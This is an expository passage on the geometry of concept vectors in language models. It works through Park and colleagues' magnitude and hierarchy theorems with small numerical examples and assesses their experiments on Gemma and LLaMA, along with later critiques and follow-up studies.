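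Adding αu multiplies the exponentiated logit of every animal word by e^{α(c+b)} and that of every other word by e^{αc}, so it multiplies the odds that the next word is an animal by e^{αb}. The definition requires these odds to rise, so b must be positive.

Finally, we can move the origin. Subtracting the vector cu from every word vector leaves all probabilities unchanged and lowers every dot product with u by c. The result, for any attribute w, is

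$$u_w^\top g(y) = \begin{cases} b_w & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute } w\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is Theorem 4 of the 2025 paper. Different features may need different shifts of the origin, but if there are as many features with linearly independent directions as there are coordinates, exactly one origin works for all of them.

Park and colleagues then define the **concept vector** as the direction multiplied by this constant, b_w u_w, so its length is b_w. If several directions qualify, they take the one with the largest constant. With this choice of length, every animal word's vector is the "animal" concept vector plus a remainder perpendicular to it, which is why it makes sense to add and subtract concepts.

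The proof treats "dog" against "eagle" as a concept in its own right, but counting only broader contrasts, such as mammal⇒bird, leads to nearly the same result. The definition must hold for every text, including texts after which "dog" is by far the most likely mammal and "eagle" by far the most likely bird. For those texts, the odds of a mammal against a bird are almost exactly the odds of "dog" against "eagle". This argument requires the model to have text vectors that single out individual words in this way.

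### Four words in three dimensions

Suppose the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product, and that "dog" is at (2, 2, 1), "cat" at (2, 2, −1), "eagle" at (2, −2, 0) and "stone" at the origin. A direction that represents "animal" must have the same dot product with all three animals. Its third coordinate must be zero for "dog" and "cat" to match, and its second must then be zero for "dog" and "eagle" to match. This leaves the direction (1, 0, 0), whose dot product with each animal is 2, so the concept vector is (2, 0, 0).

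Now take a text whose vector is (−1, 0.5, 0), and add the concept vector to it.

| | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | −1 | 0.206 | 3 | 0.458 |
| "cat" | −1 | 0.206 | 3 | 0.458 |
| "eagle" | −3 | 0.028 | 1 | 0.062 |
| "stone" | 0 | 0.560 | 0 | 0.023 |

Each animal's logit rises by 4, the square of the length, because one factor of 2 comes from the word vectors and the other from the length of the added vector. The odds of each animal against "stone" therefore grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. "Dog" remains 7.4 times as likely as "eagle".

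The vector (2, 1, 0) also makes every animal more likely relative to "stone", but it raises the logits of "dog" and "cat" by 6 and "eagle" by only 2. It therefore multiplies the odds of "dog" against "eagle" by 55, so it does not meet the stricter definition. In this example, the vector for "mammal" is (2, 2, 0), the sum of the "animal" vector and a vector at right angles to it.

### Estimating the vector from a list of words

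The theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold exactly in a real model. Gemma-2B, the model in the main experiments, has vectors with 2,048 coordinates and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so an exact direction would have to satisfy almost 256,000 equations with 2,048 unknowns. Park and colleagues don't think training finds such directions. They expect the dot products to scatter around b for words with the attribute and around zero for the rest, with a spread small compared with b.

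The simplest estimate of a concept vector is the average of the word vectors in the category, but this average reflects any imbalance in the word list. In the four-word example, the average of the three animals is (2, 0.67, 0). The second coordinate is 0.67 rather than zero because two of the three animals are mammals. Adding this average to a text vector would raise "dog" and "cat" by 5.33 and "eagle" by 2.67, which would favour mammals by a factor of about 14.

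Park and colleagues therefore use a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for finding the direction that best separates groups of points. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, restate it as a maximisation. Let μ be the average of the category's word vectors and Σ their covariance matrix. The method looks for the direction in which the average is large compared with the spread:

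$$\max_u \frac{(u^\top\mu)^2}{u^\top\Sigma\,u} \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

The concept vector is this direction scaled to length one, then multiplied by uᵀμ, the average dot product of the category's words with that unit vector. Standard discriminant analysis would also account for how the words outside the category vary, but that matters little here because whitening gives the whole vocabulary the same variance in every direction.

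A category with 50 words can vary in at most 49 directions out of 2,048, so the measured variance in all the other directions is zero and the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. Park and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator, which mixes the measured covariance with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction. They then take a pseudo-inverse, a substitute that exists even for matrices with no inverse. Without shrinkage, the pseudo-inverse would discard the right answer in the four-word example, because it ignores directions without variance and the animals don't vary at all along the correct direction. If the mixture is one-tenth equal variance, the estimate is about (2.01, 0.03, 0), very close to the true vector. With more shrinkage, the estimate moves towards the plain average.

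For Gemma, the plain average also gave a usable vector for most categories, but the words scattered more widely around the predicted value.

### The test on held-out words

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges these sets from general to specific. The category "animal" includes all the words in the sets below it, so "dog" counts as both a mammal and an animal. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

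For each category, the researchers estimated the concept vector from 70% of the words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. They divided each dot product by the squared length of the concept vector. According to the theorem, the result should be 1 for words in the category and 0 for words outside it. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most of the noun categories, and random words averaged close to 0. Results were similar for verbs and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

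Only the held-out words provide evidence here. The average for the training words is exactly 1 whatever the words are, because the length of the vector is defined as their average dot product. With 35 training words and 2,048 coordinates, some direction nearly always gives them all the same dot product, even if the words have nothing in common. The average for random words is also uninformative, because whitening places the average of the whole vocabulary at the origin.

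As a control, Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words and repeated the procedure. The held-out averages fell to about 0, so the original values near 1 depend on which vector belongs to which word and aren't produced by the procedure alone. The held-out average tests the concept vector's length as well as its direction. If the average were 0.5, the vector could still separate animals from other words, but it would be too long.

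The test makes the result look stronger than it is, partly because the word lists contain several forms of the same word. If the split treats each form separately, "dogs" and "Dog" can be in the training set while "dog" is in the test set, and their vectors are probably very similar. When a word has four forms and one is in the test set, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set. The shuffled control doesn't address this, because shuffling also destroys the resemblance between "dog" and "dogs". A stricter test would keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split.

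The comparison with random words is also lenient. A random token from Gemma's vocabulary is often a fragment, a piece of code or a word in another language, while the WordNet lists contain whole English words. A vector representing little more than "common English noun" would also separate these two groups. According to the theorem, "stone" and "table" should score zero on "animal" too, but it is hard to tell from an average over random tokens whether they do.

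Nava and Wyart repeated the test on Gemma 2B with the same estimator, and held-out words again scored higher than random or shuffled ones. They found the same pattern, with more scatter, in artificial word vectors computed only from a fitted rule for how often related words occur near each other, so the result doesn't require anything specific to a language model.

### How much the logits change

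Another experiment compares related categories directly, which partly makes up for the lenient comparison with random tokens. For pairs of categories such as plants and animals, Park and colleagues subtracted one concept vector from the other to get a vector for the contrast. They scaled this vector to length one and calculated how much adding it to a text vector would change the log-odds between the two words in every plant-animal pair. They did the same for pairs of words in a narrower contrast, such as mammal⇒reptile, whose log-odds should not change.

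| Contrast added | Words compared | Average change in log-odds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | plant and animal | 5.13 | 1.17 |
| plant⇒animal | mammal and reptile | −0.06 | 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | fluid and solid | 9.83 | 1.11 |
| fluid⇒solid | crystal and food | 0.38 | 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | scientist and contestant | 14.42 | 0.95 |
| scientist⇒contestant | athlete and player | −0.15 | 1.14 |

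On average, adding the vector changes the odds of an animal against a plant by a factor of about 170 and hardly changes the odds of a reptile against a mammal, as the stricter definition requires. This is better evidence than the comparison with random tokens, because the words for plants and animals are all ordinary English nouns.

The standard deviations are less favourable. An exact representation would give the same change for every pair, so the standard deviation would be 0. For a typical mammal and reptile, the change is about 1.2 in one direction or the other, so adding the vector changes their relative probability by a factor of more than three. After whitening, the dot product with any vector of length one has a standard deviation of 1 across the vocabulary, so the difference between two random tokens has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The standard deviations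 for the three narrower contrasts are similar, between 1.14 and 1.54. Adding the vector therefore preserves the balance between mammals and reptiles as groups, but it disturbs individual pairs of words about as much as it would disturb random pairs.

For these calculations, Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from all the words in each category, including the words they then compared. The large changes would probably be somewhat smaller for new words, especially in small categories, where the estimate can fit each word more closely. The calculations use no text, since the change in log-odds is the same for every text. Because the vectors were scaled to length one, the experiment tests the directions of the contrasts, not the lengths of the concept vectors.

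### What the length measures

Whitening also makes the length easy to interpret. It gives the dot products of the whole vocabulary with a given direction an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimated length of the "animal" vector is therefore how many standard deviations the average animal word lies above the average word in that vector's direction.

This has an awkward consequence. Suppose that animals make up a share p of the vocabulary and that the theorem holds exactly, so the dot product is b for animals and the same lower value for everything else. The variance of such a two-valued quantity is p(1 − p)b². Whitening sets it to 1, so

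$$b = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

In the ideal case, the length depends only on how many words the category has. A category with 1,000 of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would have a vector of length 16, and one with 50 tokens would have a vector of length 72. A length of 2, as in the four-word example, would require half of the vocabulary to be animal words. In a real model the words scatter, so the gap between the two groups is smaller than this formula gives, and the length depends on both the size of the category and how much its words scatter. A longer vector for "dog" than for "animal" therefore doesn't show that the model represents dogs more strongly.

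The length also depends on the arbitrary choice of equal variances in the causal inner product. The choice of origin matters less. In the exact theorem, b is the difference between the dot products of an animal word and a non-animal word, so moving the origin doesn't change it. Only the estimate depends on the origin, which Park and colleagues place at the average word vector. If 1% of the vocabulary were animals, this would make the estimated length 1% too small.

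The length of a concept vector depends only on the stored word vectors, so it doesn't change from text to text. The "animal" vector has the same length whether the text is "The vet bandaged the paw of the" or "The committee approved the". The probability that the next word is an animal does differ between these texts, because it depends on the text vector. The activation strengths of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vector for a text into a sum of learned directions, also change with the text. The length is also different from the distance one has to move a text vector to change the output, since the definition allows any positive multiple of the concept vector.

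The model's confidence is closer to the length of the text vector, and the length of a concept vector doesn't measure it. Doubling the text vector doubles every difference between logits, which has the same effect as halving the temperature, the number that all logits are divided by before the softmax. This raises the probability of the word that was already most likely. In the four-word example, doubling the original text vector to (−2, 1, 0) raises the probability of "stone" from 0.56 to 0.79 and lowers the combined probability of the animals from 0.44 to 0.21. Adding the "animal" vector to the original text vector instead raises their combined probability to 0.98.

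### Words that do not fit the theorem

The theorem assumes that every word either is or isn't an animal word. Ambiguous words break this assumption. "Seal" has only one word vector, which has to give the word a high logit both after a sentence about ice floes and after one about an envelope. Training might plausibly produce a compromise, such as giving "seal" half the usual dot product with the "animal" direction. In the four-word example, adding the concept vector would then raise the logit of "seal" by 2 and that of "dog" by 4, so "dog" would become about seven times as likely relative to "seal". That would contradict the definition if "seal" counts as an animal word. If it doesn't, the change in its odds against "stone" would contradict the definition instead.

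The WordNet lists put a word with several meanings in the categories for each meaning, which probably explains some of the scatter among the held-out words. One test would be to check whether the words with low projections are mostly ambiguous. Park and colleagues report averages and spreads for each category but don't separate out the ambiguous words. Nava and Wyart avoided the problem by excluding ambiguous words from their study of word hierarchies, and they say that how models use context to represent such words is an open question.

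Borderline members are another difficulty because people disagree about where a category ends. Park and colleagues accept that their theorem makes membership all-or-nothing, so that in an exact representation "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people don't judge categories this way. People rate an orange as a better example of a fruit than a squash, and a dress as a better example of clothing than a bandaid.

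*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared human typicality ratings for 1,049 items in 34 categories with the vectors of more than 40 language models. Grouping the items by the similarity of their input-layer vectors gave groups that matched the human categories fairly well, with an average score of about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the vectors contained little information about which members were typical. For most models, the correlation between an item's typicality rating and the similarity of its vector to the vector for the category's name was below 0.2.

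The low correlation is only weak support for the theorem, under which typicality should make no difference to the dot product with a concept vector. Similarity to the vector for the word "fruit" differs from the dot product with an estimated vector for the concept "fruit", and a noisy measure would also produce a low correlation. A more direct test would be to project "squash" and "bandaid" onto the concept vectors for fruit and clothing. Values near 0 or 1 would fit the theorem, and values in between would suggest that concept membership is graded in the last layer.

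Typicality could still affect what a model predicts without contradicting the theorem. After "Birds such as the", a model may well give "robin" a higher probability than "penguin". The text's vector can differ from that of a neutral text in several directions, including one for typical or common birds, and the definition constrains only the "bird" direction.

The most serious limitation is that the vocabulary splits so many words into several tokens. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, found that for most models, less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual WordNet are single tokens. The proportion is presumably higher for common English nouns.

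Splitting words into tokens affects both how many words one can study and what a concept vector does. Suppose a tokenizer splits "armadillo" into "arm" and "adillo". To write the word, the model first has to produce "arm", which isn't an animal word and so has a dot product of zero with the "animal" direction. Adding the "animal" vector at this step raises the logit of "dog" but doesn't change the logit of "arm", so the model becomes less likely to write "armadillo" relative to "dog". A vector that represented "animal" exactly for single tokens would therefore steer the model away from animals whose names start with an unrelated token.

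Valois and colleagues suggest representing a word as an ordered sequence of its token vectors and a concept as an average of such sequences. The order matters because Gemma 2, for example, splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the same tokens in reverse spell "mitad", Spanish for "half". To support the proposal, Valois and colleagues report that the token vectors are linearly independent in over 99% of words. This is less informative than it sounds, because a handful of vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost always be linearly independent.

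Another way to include longer names is to use the vectors inside the network. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, took the vector at the last token of a name such as "Babe Ruth", where the network has read the whole name. They trained linear maps from the vectors of names to those of their categories, and derived a direction for each category. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right category for 72% of organisms and 89% of people in branches of the hierarchy held out of training. However, Sakata and colleagues scale every category vector to length one. The constant in the magnitude theorem comes from the softmax and the stored word vectors, and the theorem gives no corresponding length for a category in the intermediate layers.

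## Categories and hierarchies built from concept vectors

Once "mammal" and "bird" each have a vector with a definite length, one can subtract the mammal vector from the bird vector. If the magnitude theorem holds exactly, the difference's dot product is positive with every bird word, negative with every mammal word, and zero with every other word. Adding the difference to a text vector makes birds more likely relative to mammals, without favouring one bird over another or one mammal over another, so it represents the contrast mammal⇒bird. Park and colleagues use such differences to describe whole categories and the hierarchy that connects them.

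### The shape of a category

A categorical concept has several values. For example, "kind of animal" can be mammal, bird, fish or reptile. Park and colleagues represent a categorical concept as a **polytope**, the smallest shape without dents that contains the concept vectors of all its values. Two values give a line segment, three usually give a triangle, and four usually give a tetrahedron.

A segment, a triangle and a tetrahedron are all **simplices**, shapes in which each corner after the first adds a dimension. Four points in a plane don't form a simplex, and neither do three points on a line. Proposition 9 of the 2025 paper gives a condition under which the polytope is a simplex. The values must exclude one another, and for every way of dividing the probability among them, some text vector must produce that division. (A softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so the condition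 can only cover divisions that give every value some probability.)

Suppose the word vectors for "small", "medium" and "large" lay at equal steps along a line. The logit of "medium" would then be the average of the other two logits. The model could never give "small" and "large" high probabilities and "medium" a low one, which might be the right prediction after "The shop had sold out of the middle size, so she bought the". The paper's proof includes a similar argument about concept vectors. If the vectors for three values form a triangle, moving a text vector in the direction that runs from one side to the opposite corner, at right angles to that side, changes the probability of that corner's value without changing the odds between the other two. If the three vectors lie on a line, no direction along that line has this effect.

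In the exact theory, the polytope is a simplex even without the condition on probabilities. The "bird" vector has a positive dot product with "eagle", while the "mammal" and "fish" vectors, and any combination of them, have a dot product of zero with "eagle". So the "bird" vector can't be a combination of the others. The same argument applies to every value, so the vectors form a simplex whenever the values exclude one another and each has an exact concept vector. A simplex therefore doesn't show that a category is natural, because {dog, sandwich, running}, which Park and colleagues give as an example of an unnatural category, also forms one.

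Park and colleagues presented the simplex result as one of two main results in a July 2024 workshop talk, but the published paper defines the polytope in general and leaves the simplex to an appendix. Simplices in the last layer were already known. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites 2020 work on neural collapse, in which a classification network's vectors for each category tend to converge on one corner of a simplex.

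### The hierarchy theorem

The main result about hierarchies, Theorem 8, lists four pairs of vectors that must be perpendicular if all the concept vectors involved exist.

| Part | What is perpendicular | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A concept and the step from it to a more specific concept | animal, and mammal − animal |
| (b) | A concept and a contrast between two of its subconcepts | animal, and bird − mammal |
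| (c) | A contrast and a narrower contrast within one of its sides | animal − plant, and bird − mammal |
| (d) | Two successive steps down the hierarchy | mammal − animal, and dog − mammal |

To prove part (a), write ℓ_w for the concept vector of w, whose length is b_w. The magnitude theorem gives it a dot product of b_w² with every word that has the attribute and zero with every other word. Let w be "animal" and z be "mammal". Then

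$$(\ell_z - \ell_w)^\top g(y) = \begin{cases} b_z^2 - b_w^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is a mammal}\\ -b_w^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is another animal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Adding ℓ_z − ℓ_w to a text vector multiplies the odds of any mammal against any other animal by the same factor, but doesn't change the odds between two mammals or between two other animals. It therefore represents the contrast between other animals and mammals. This contrast is subordinate to "animal", so under the stricter definition, adding ℓ_w can't change it. From this, Park and colleagues conclude that ℓ_w must be perpendicular to ℓ_z − ℓ_w "by the property of the causal inner product".

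Part (b) follows in one line. Part (a) is equivalent to ℓ_wᵀℓ_z = ‖ℓ_w‖², and this holds for "mammal" and for "bird". Both have the same dot product with "animal", so

$$\ell_w^\top(\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}) = \|\ell_w\|^2 - \|\ell_w\|^2 = 0$$

For part (c), the contrast between mammals and birds lies entirely within "not a plant", so it is perpendicular to the "plant" vector by the reasoning of part (a). It is also perpendicular to the "animal" vector, and therefore to the difference between the two. Part (d) follows from multiplying out the product and applying part (a) to each pair of nested concepts.

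Part (a) means that the vectors for all kinds of animal end on one flat surface, which passes through the tip of the "animal" vector at right angles to it, so the polytope for "kind of animal" lies in that surface. Part (d) means that the vector for "dog" is the sum of three mutually perpendicular vectors: the one for "animal", one for what distinguishes mammals from animals in general, and one for what distinguishes dogs from mammals in general. Each step down the hierarchy makes the concept vector longer.

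In the four-word example, "dog" is at (2, 2, 1), "cat" at (2, 2, −1), "eagle" at (2, −2, 0) and "stone" at the origin. The concept vectors are (2, 0, 0) for animal, (2, 2, 0) for mammal and (2, −2, 0) for bird. Mammal minus animal is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to animal, as part (a) requires. Bird minus mammal is (0, −4, 0), which is also perpendicular to animal, as part (b) requires. Both results depend on the vectors' lengths. If we scaled animal and mammal to length one before subtracting, the angle between mammal minus animal and animal would be about 112°.

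### What the proof assumes about the inner product

The same example also shows a weakness in the proof of part (a). Only one direction has equal dot products with "cat", "eagle" and "stone" and a larger one with "dog". It gives a concept vector for "dog" of about (0.44, 0.44, 1.78). This vector is exact, because its dot product with "dog" equals its squared length and its dot products with the other three words are zero. Subtracting the mammal vector from it gives about (−1.56, −1.56, 1.78). The angle between this difference and the mammal vector is 141°, so part (a) fails even though every concept involved has an exact vector.

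The failure comes from the appeal to the causal inner product. The stricter definition guarantees that the "mammal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between the *word* vectors of "dog" and "cat". Part (a) requires it to be perpendicular to the difference between two *concept* vectors, which can point in a different direction. The 2023 definition of the causal inner product requires right angles only between causally separable concepts, and "mammal" isn't separable from a contrast between kinds of mammal. The theorem therefore requires an inner product that also makes these concept vectors and differences perpendicular. In the example, the ordinary dot product does this for mammals and birds but not for dogs and cats. Multiplying the third coordinate of the word vectors by 2.83 and dividing that of the text vectors by the same number would make the last angle 90° without changing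 any probabilities.

Whitening nearly provides this property when categories are small. The dot product of two whitened vectors equals the covariance of the words' scores on them, as in the plots of word scores from the 2023 paper. A word's score on an exact concept vector takes one of two values, depending on whether the word belongs to the category. The cosine between two such vectors is therefore the correlation between membership in the two categories.

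Suppose that animals make up 2% of the vocabulary and half of them are mammals. The cosine between the animal vector and the difference vector, mammal minus animal, is then −0.01, so the two are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between the animal and mammal vectors is 0.70. For small categories, the cosine between parent and child is roughly the square root of the fraction of the parent's words that belong to the child, so a child with a tenth of its parent's words would have a cosine of about 0.32 with its parent. A large cosine between parent and child can therefore reflect how much their word lists overlap.

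### Whether mammal and bird should be similar

Park and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that the cosine between the vectors for mammal and bird "should be substantial", because each consists of the animal vector plus a perpendicular remainder. They argue that categories that are close in WordNet should generally have similar vectors too.

This doesn't follow. Writing r for the remainders, we have

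$$\ell_{\text{mammal}}^\top \ell_{\text{bird}} = \|\ell_{\text{animal}}\|^2 + r_{\text{mammal}}^\top r_{\text{bird}}$$

The first term is positive, but the theorem guarantees only that each remainder is perpendicular to the animal vector. The remainders can point in opposite directions, so their dot product can be negative and cancel the first term. In the four-word example, the remainders are (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0), whose dot product is −4. The squared length of the animal vector is 4, so the cosine between mammal and bird is zero.

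In whitened coordinates, the cosine between exact concept vectors is the correlation between memberships, which is slightly negative for two categories that exclude each other. If mammals and birds each make up 1% of the vocabulary, the cosine is −0.01. The exact theory therefore predicts that sibling categories will be almost perpendicular. This is because an exact "mammal" vector has the same dot product with "eagle" as with "stone", so it contains no information that birds are more like mammals than stones are.

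A clearly positive cosine between sibling concepts that share no words would therefore depart from the exact theory. It would mean that words scoring high on "mammal" also tend to score high on "bird", for example because "eagle" has a higher dot product with the mammal vector than "stone" does. The paper's inference needs an extra premise, such as that the remainders are unrelated to each other or that words for different animals have generally similar vectors.

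Such a departure is likely because the estimation method uses only the words inside the category. For example, it does not push the dot product of "eagle" with the mammal vector towards zero. In effect, it uses the origin, which is the average word vector, to represent all non-members, although birds may be far from average.

If "eagle" is at (2, −1, 0) instead of (2, −2, 0), it is more similar to "dog" and "cat". Exact concept vectors still exist, but they differ from the estimates. The estimates again use a shrinkage mixture that is one-tenth equal variance, and the estimate for "bird", which has only one word, is that word's vector.

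| | "eagle" at (2, −2, 0), exact | "eagle" at (2, −1, 0), exact | "eagle" at (2, −1, 0), estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2.02, 0.05, 0) |
| Mammal | (2, 2, 0) | (1.2, 2.4, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Bird | (2, −2, 0) | (1.5, −1.5, 0) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Cosine of mammal and bird | 0 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Cosine of mammal − animal and animal | 0 | −0.32 | 0.01 |

For the same four words, the cosine between sibling vectors has opposite signs for the exact and estimated vectors. The estimated mammal vector has a dot product of 8 with "dog" and 2 with "eagle", so adding it to a text vector would also make "eagle" more likely relative to "stone". Yet the estimates satisfy part (a) almost perfectly, while the exact vectors violate it because the ordinary dot product lacks the required property here. A parent vector can therefore be at right angles to the step to its child while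 sibling vectors are similar, but the similarity comes from the positions of the words and how the method uses them.

### The cosine maps

Park and colleagues compared two maps of the noun categories they took from WordNet. One shows how close each pair of categories is in the hierarchy, calculated as 1/(1 + the number of steps between them). The other shows the cosine between the categories' vectors in Gemma-2B, each estimated from all the words in its category. The maps look alike, with higher cosines for parents, children and siblings than for distant categories. An enlarged map of 15 categories from "animal" down to "odd-toed ungulate" shows the same pattern. The similarity between siblings disappears when the researchers shuffle the vectors among the words, so it depends on what the words mean or how people use them.

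The paper gives no correlation between the two maps and no average cosine for siblings, so readers have to judge the resemblance by eye. Some of the similarity probably also comes from words that the categories share. A category in WordNet can have several parents. For example, "dog" falls under both "domestic animal" and "carnivore", which are both on the enlarged map. Because these two categories share members, even exact concept vectors for them would have a positive cosine.

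The maps are good evidence that related categories have related vectors in the last layer. But sibling categories that share no words also have similar vectors, which is evidence against an exact version of the theory. In that version, the mammal vector would be no closer to the bird vector than to most others. Nava and Wyart found that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, which may explain the similarity. If a model gives such words similar vectors, this estimator would produce positive cosines between sibling categories.

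Siblings' remainders also only partly cancel in measurements on other kinds of vectors. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 25 vision models and 19 language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They represented each concept by the average of the whitened internal vectors for its examples, and took the relations between concepts from WordNet. The average cosine was 0.72 between parent and child, and 0.00 between the parent and the step from parent to child. The steps from a parent to two of its children had an average cosine of −0.30, so they pointed partly in opposite directions.

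If these averages describe one typical family with children of equal length, the cosine between siblings is about 0.37, so siblings in these models are fairly similar. The shared parent component contributes 0.72², or 0.52, and the opposed remainders subtract 0.30 × 0.48, or 0.14. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this experiment, because the vectors are averages over examples from inside the networks and have no direct connection to the softmax.

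Marinov and colleagues found a related pattern for languages. In Qwen3-4B, English, German, Dutch and Swedish form a tetrahedron that is roughly at right angles to the direction for the Germanic family as a whole. The other two models and the four Romance languages gave similar results. Almost any four points form a tetrahedron, so the more informative result is the right angle, which is the counterpart of part (b). Marinov and colleagues also report that more closely related languages lie closer together. The exact theory predicts neither this nor the similarity between mammals and birds, because in that theory the distance between siblings depends only on the lengths of their vectors.

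### Right angles in the WordNet hierarchy

Park and colleagues tested the theorem directly on the same noun categories. For each category, they subtracted the parent's vector from the child's and calculated the cosine between the result and the parent's vector. According to part (a), this cosine should be zero. When a category had several parents, they used only one, and they merged any parent that had only one child with that child.

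The cosines were close to zero across the hierarchy, even when the researchers estimated each vector from a separate random 70% of the category's words, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. The test of part (d), which compares the step from grandparent to parent with the step from parent to child, gave the same result, as did both tests on WordNet's verbs. Nava and Wyart later repeated the test of part (a) on Gemma 2B and found the same.

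Park and colleagues repeated the noun experiments on LLaMA-3-8B and found the same pattern in the cosine map and in the tests of parts (a) and (d). The result is therefore less likely to depend on a peculiarity of Gemma, such as its use of the same vectors for reading and scoring words. The controls with shuffled vectors and random parents test whether nested lists of unrelated words would also give near-zero cosines, in which case such cosines would be unsurprising in either model.

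The paper's pictures illustrate parts (b) and (c) for animals. WordNet divides animals into groups such as "chordate" and "invertebrate", so the researchers instead had ChatGPT-4 list animals and plants, and checked the lists by hand. They sorted the animals into mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, then projected all 256,000 of Gemma's word vectors onto planes and three-dimensional spaces spanned by a few concept vectors. The words for mammals, birds and fish gather near the three corners of a triangle, and the animal vector is perpendicular to the triangle. The pictures make the theorem easy to understand but add little evidence, because the researchers estimated the vectors from all the listed words and then plotted the same words.

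### The ordinary inner product

The right angles depend on whitening. Park and colleagues repeated the test from part (a) on Gemma's word vectors, subtracting the average but not rescaling, which keeps the ordinary Euclidean inner product. The cosines between parents and the steps to their children were no longer close to zero.

One would expect this if the theorem is right, since the theorem requires a suitable inner product. But the comparison doesn't show that whitening reveals a hierarchy of meanings, because it used vectors estimated from all the words in each category. With this method, even shuffled word vectors gave near-zero cosines after whitening. The comparison also covers only Gemma. In the 2023 experiments on separable concepts, the ordinary inner product worked almost as well as the causal one for LLaMA-2, so the right angles in the hierarchy might appear in that model without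 whitening.

Gemma's unwhitened vectors still contain information about the hierarchy, although they lack the right angles between parents and the steps to their children. Nava and Wyart took sets of words that form small branching trees in WordNet and looked at the directions in which the words' vectors vary most. The theory they tested predicts that the leading directions separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and that later ones separate finer branches, such as birds and fish. Gemma's vectors matched this prediction much better than shuffled vectors did, both with whitening and with centring alone.

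## Whether the geometry comes from meaning or from high dimension

Two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of coordinates are almost perpendicular. The cosine between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For Gemma-2B, with 2,048 coordinates, that is about 0.022, so a typical random pair is within 1.3 degrees of a right angle. A cosine near zero between two concept vectors could therefore reflect how the model represents their meanings, or be what vectors computed from any two lists of words would give.

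In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the geometry comes from high dimension. They call the right angles and polytopes of the 2025 paper "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They are right about only some of that paper's results.

### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

The critique began as a shorter forum post in September 2024, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The post ran Park and colleagues' code on two new sets of word lists, both written by ChatGPT. One set had emotion words under six headings, such as joy ("mirth", "thrill", "bliss") and sadness ("dejection", "anguish", "melancholy"). The other had five lists of about a hundred unrelated objects. One of these lists began "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus", "submarine".

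Both sets produced pictures much like those for animals. The nonsense lists formed the corners of a simplex, and their vectors seemed to be at right angles, just as "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal" did. For the longer version, Golechha and colleagues also replaced Gemma's trained word vectors with random ones. The animal categories still formed polytopes and right angles, even though random vectors contain no information about animals.

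A short calculation shows why the corners appear. Suppose every word in the vocabulary has a random vector in 2,048 dimensions. We average the vectors of 100 words, then score every word by its dot product with the average, divided by the average's squared length. The 100 words score about 1, because each contributes a hundredth of itself to the average, and all other words score about 0. The scores scatter around these values with a standard deviation of √(100/2048), or 0.22, so the two groups hardly overlap. A plot of the same words used to estimate the vectors will therefore show tidy clusters for any lists of this size.

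Both posts address the first version of the paper, from June 2024, which had won first prize at a workshop. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines". A second version, posted on 9 October 2024, added controls with random parents and shuffled word vectors, and the published paper keeps them. The longer critique adds proofs, but its experiments still concern the first version's pictures, so it doesn't show whether the later controls work.

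The comments also contain objections to the critique. The critique assumed that joy and sadness should have opposite vectors, and treated a picture in which the two looked perpendicular as a sign that whitening had destroyed the relationship. The paper's author pointed out that the picture used vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, but none for joy. After estimating vectors for joy and sadness from the same word lists, he reported a cosine of 0.22 between them, and 0.68 between sadness and the vector for sadness minus joy. A cosine of 0.22 is about ten times what chance would predict, so the vectors for joy and sadness are somewhat similar, rather than opposite or perpendicular. This makes sense if words for emotions resemble one another whichever emotion they name.

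Golechha and colleagues still worried about steering, because subtracting a "joy" vector would not then produce sadness. But the theory doesn't require it to. Replacing joy with sadness means adding the sadness vector minus the joy vector, which can favour sad words over joyful ones even if the two concepts have something in common.

Another reader suspected that ChatGPT's "random" lists might not be random enough, and drew tokens directly from Gemma's vocabulary. These lists also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This difference would be expected if the animal words share a component that random tokens lack, because a shared component survives averaging and makes the average longer. The distance of the corners from the centre can therefore help distinguish the animal categories from random lists, even though both form simplices.

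A third reader objected to the original picture of "animal" and "mammal". The mammal words are in both lists, so they score high on both axes by construction. The code also removes the animal part of the mammal vector before drawing the second axis, so the axes are perpendicular regardless of the data. The same is true of the nonsense version, so neither picture is a good test.

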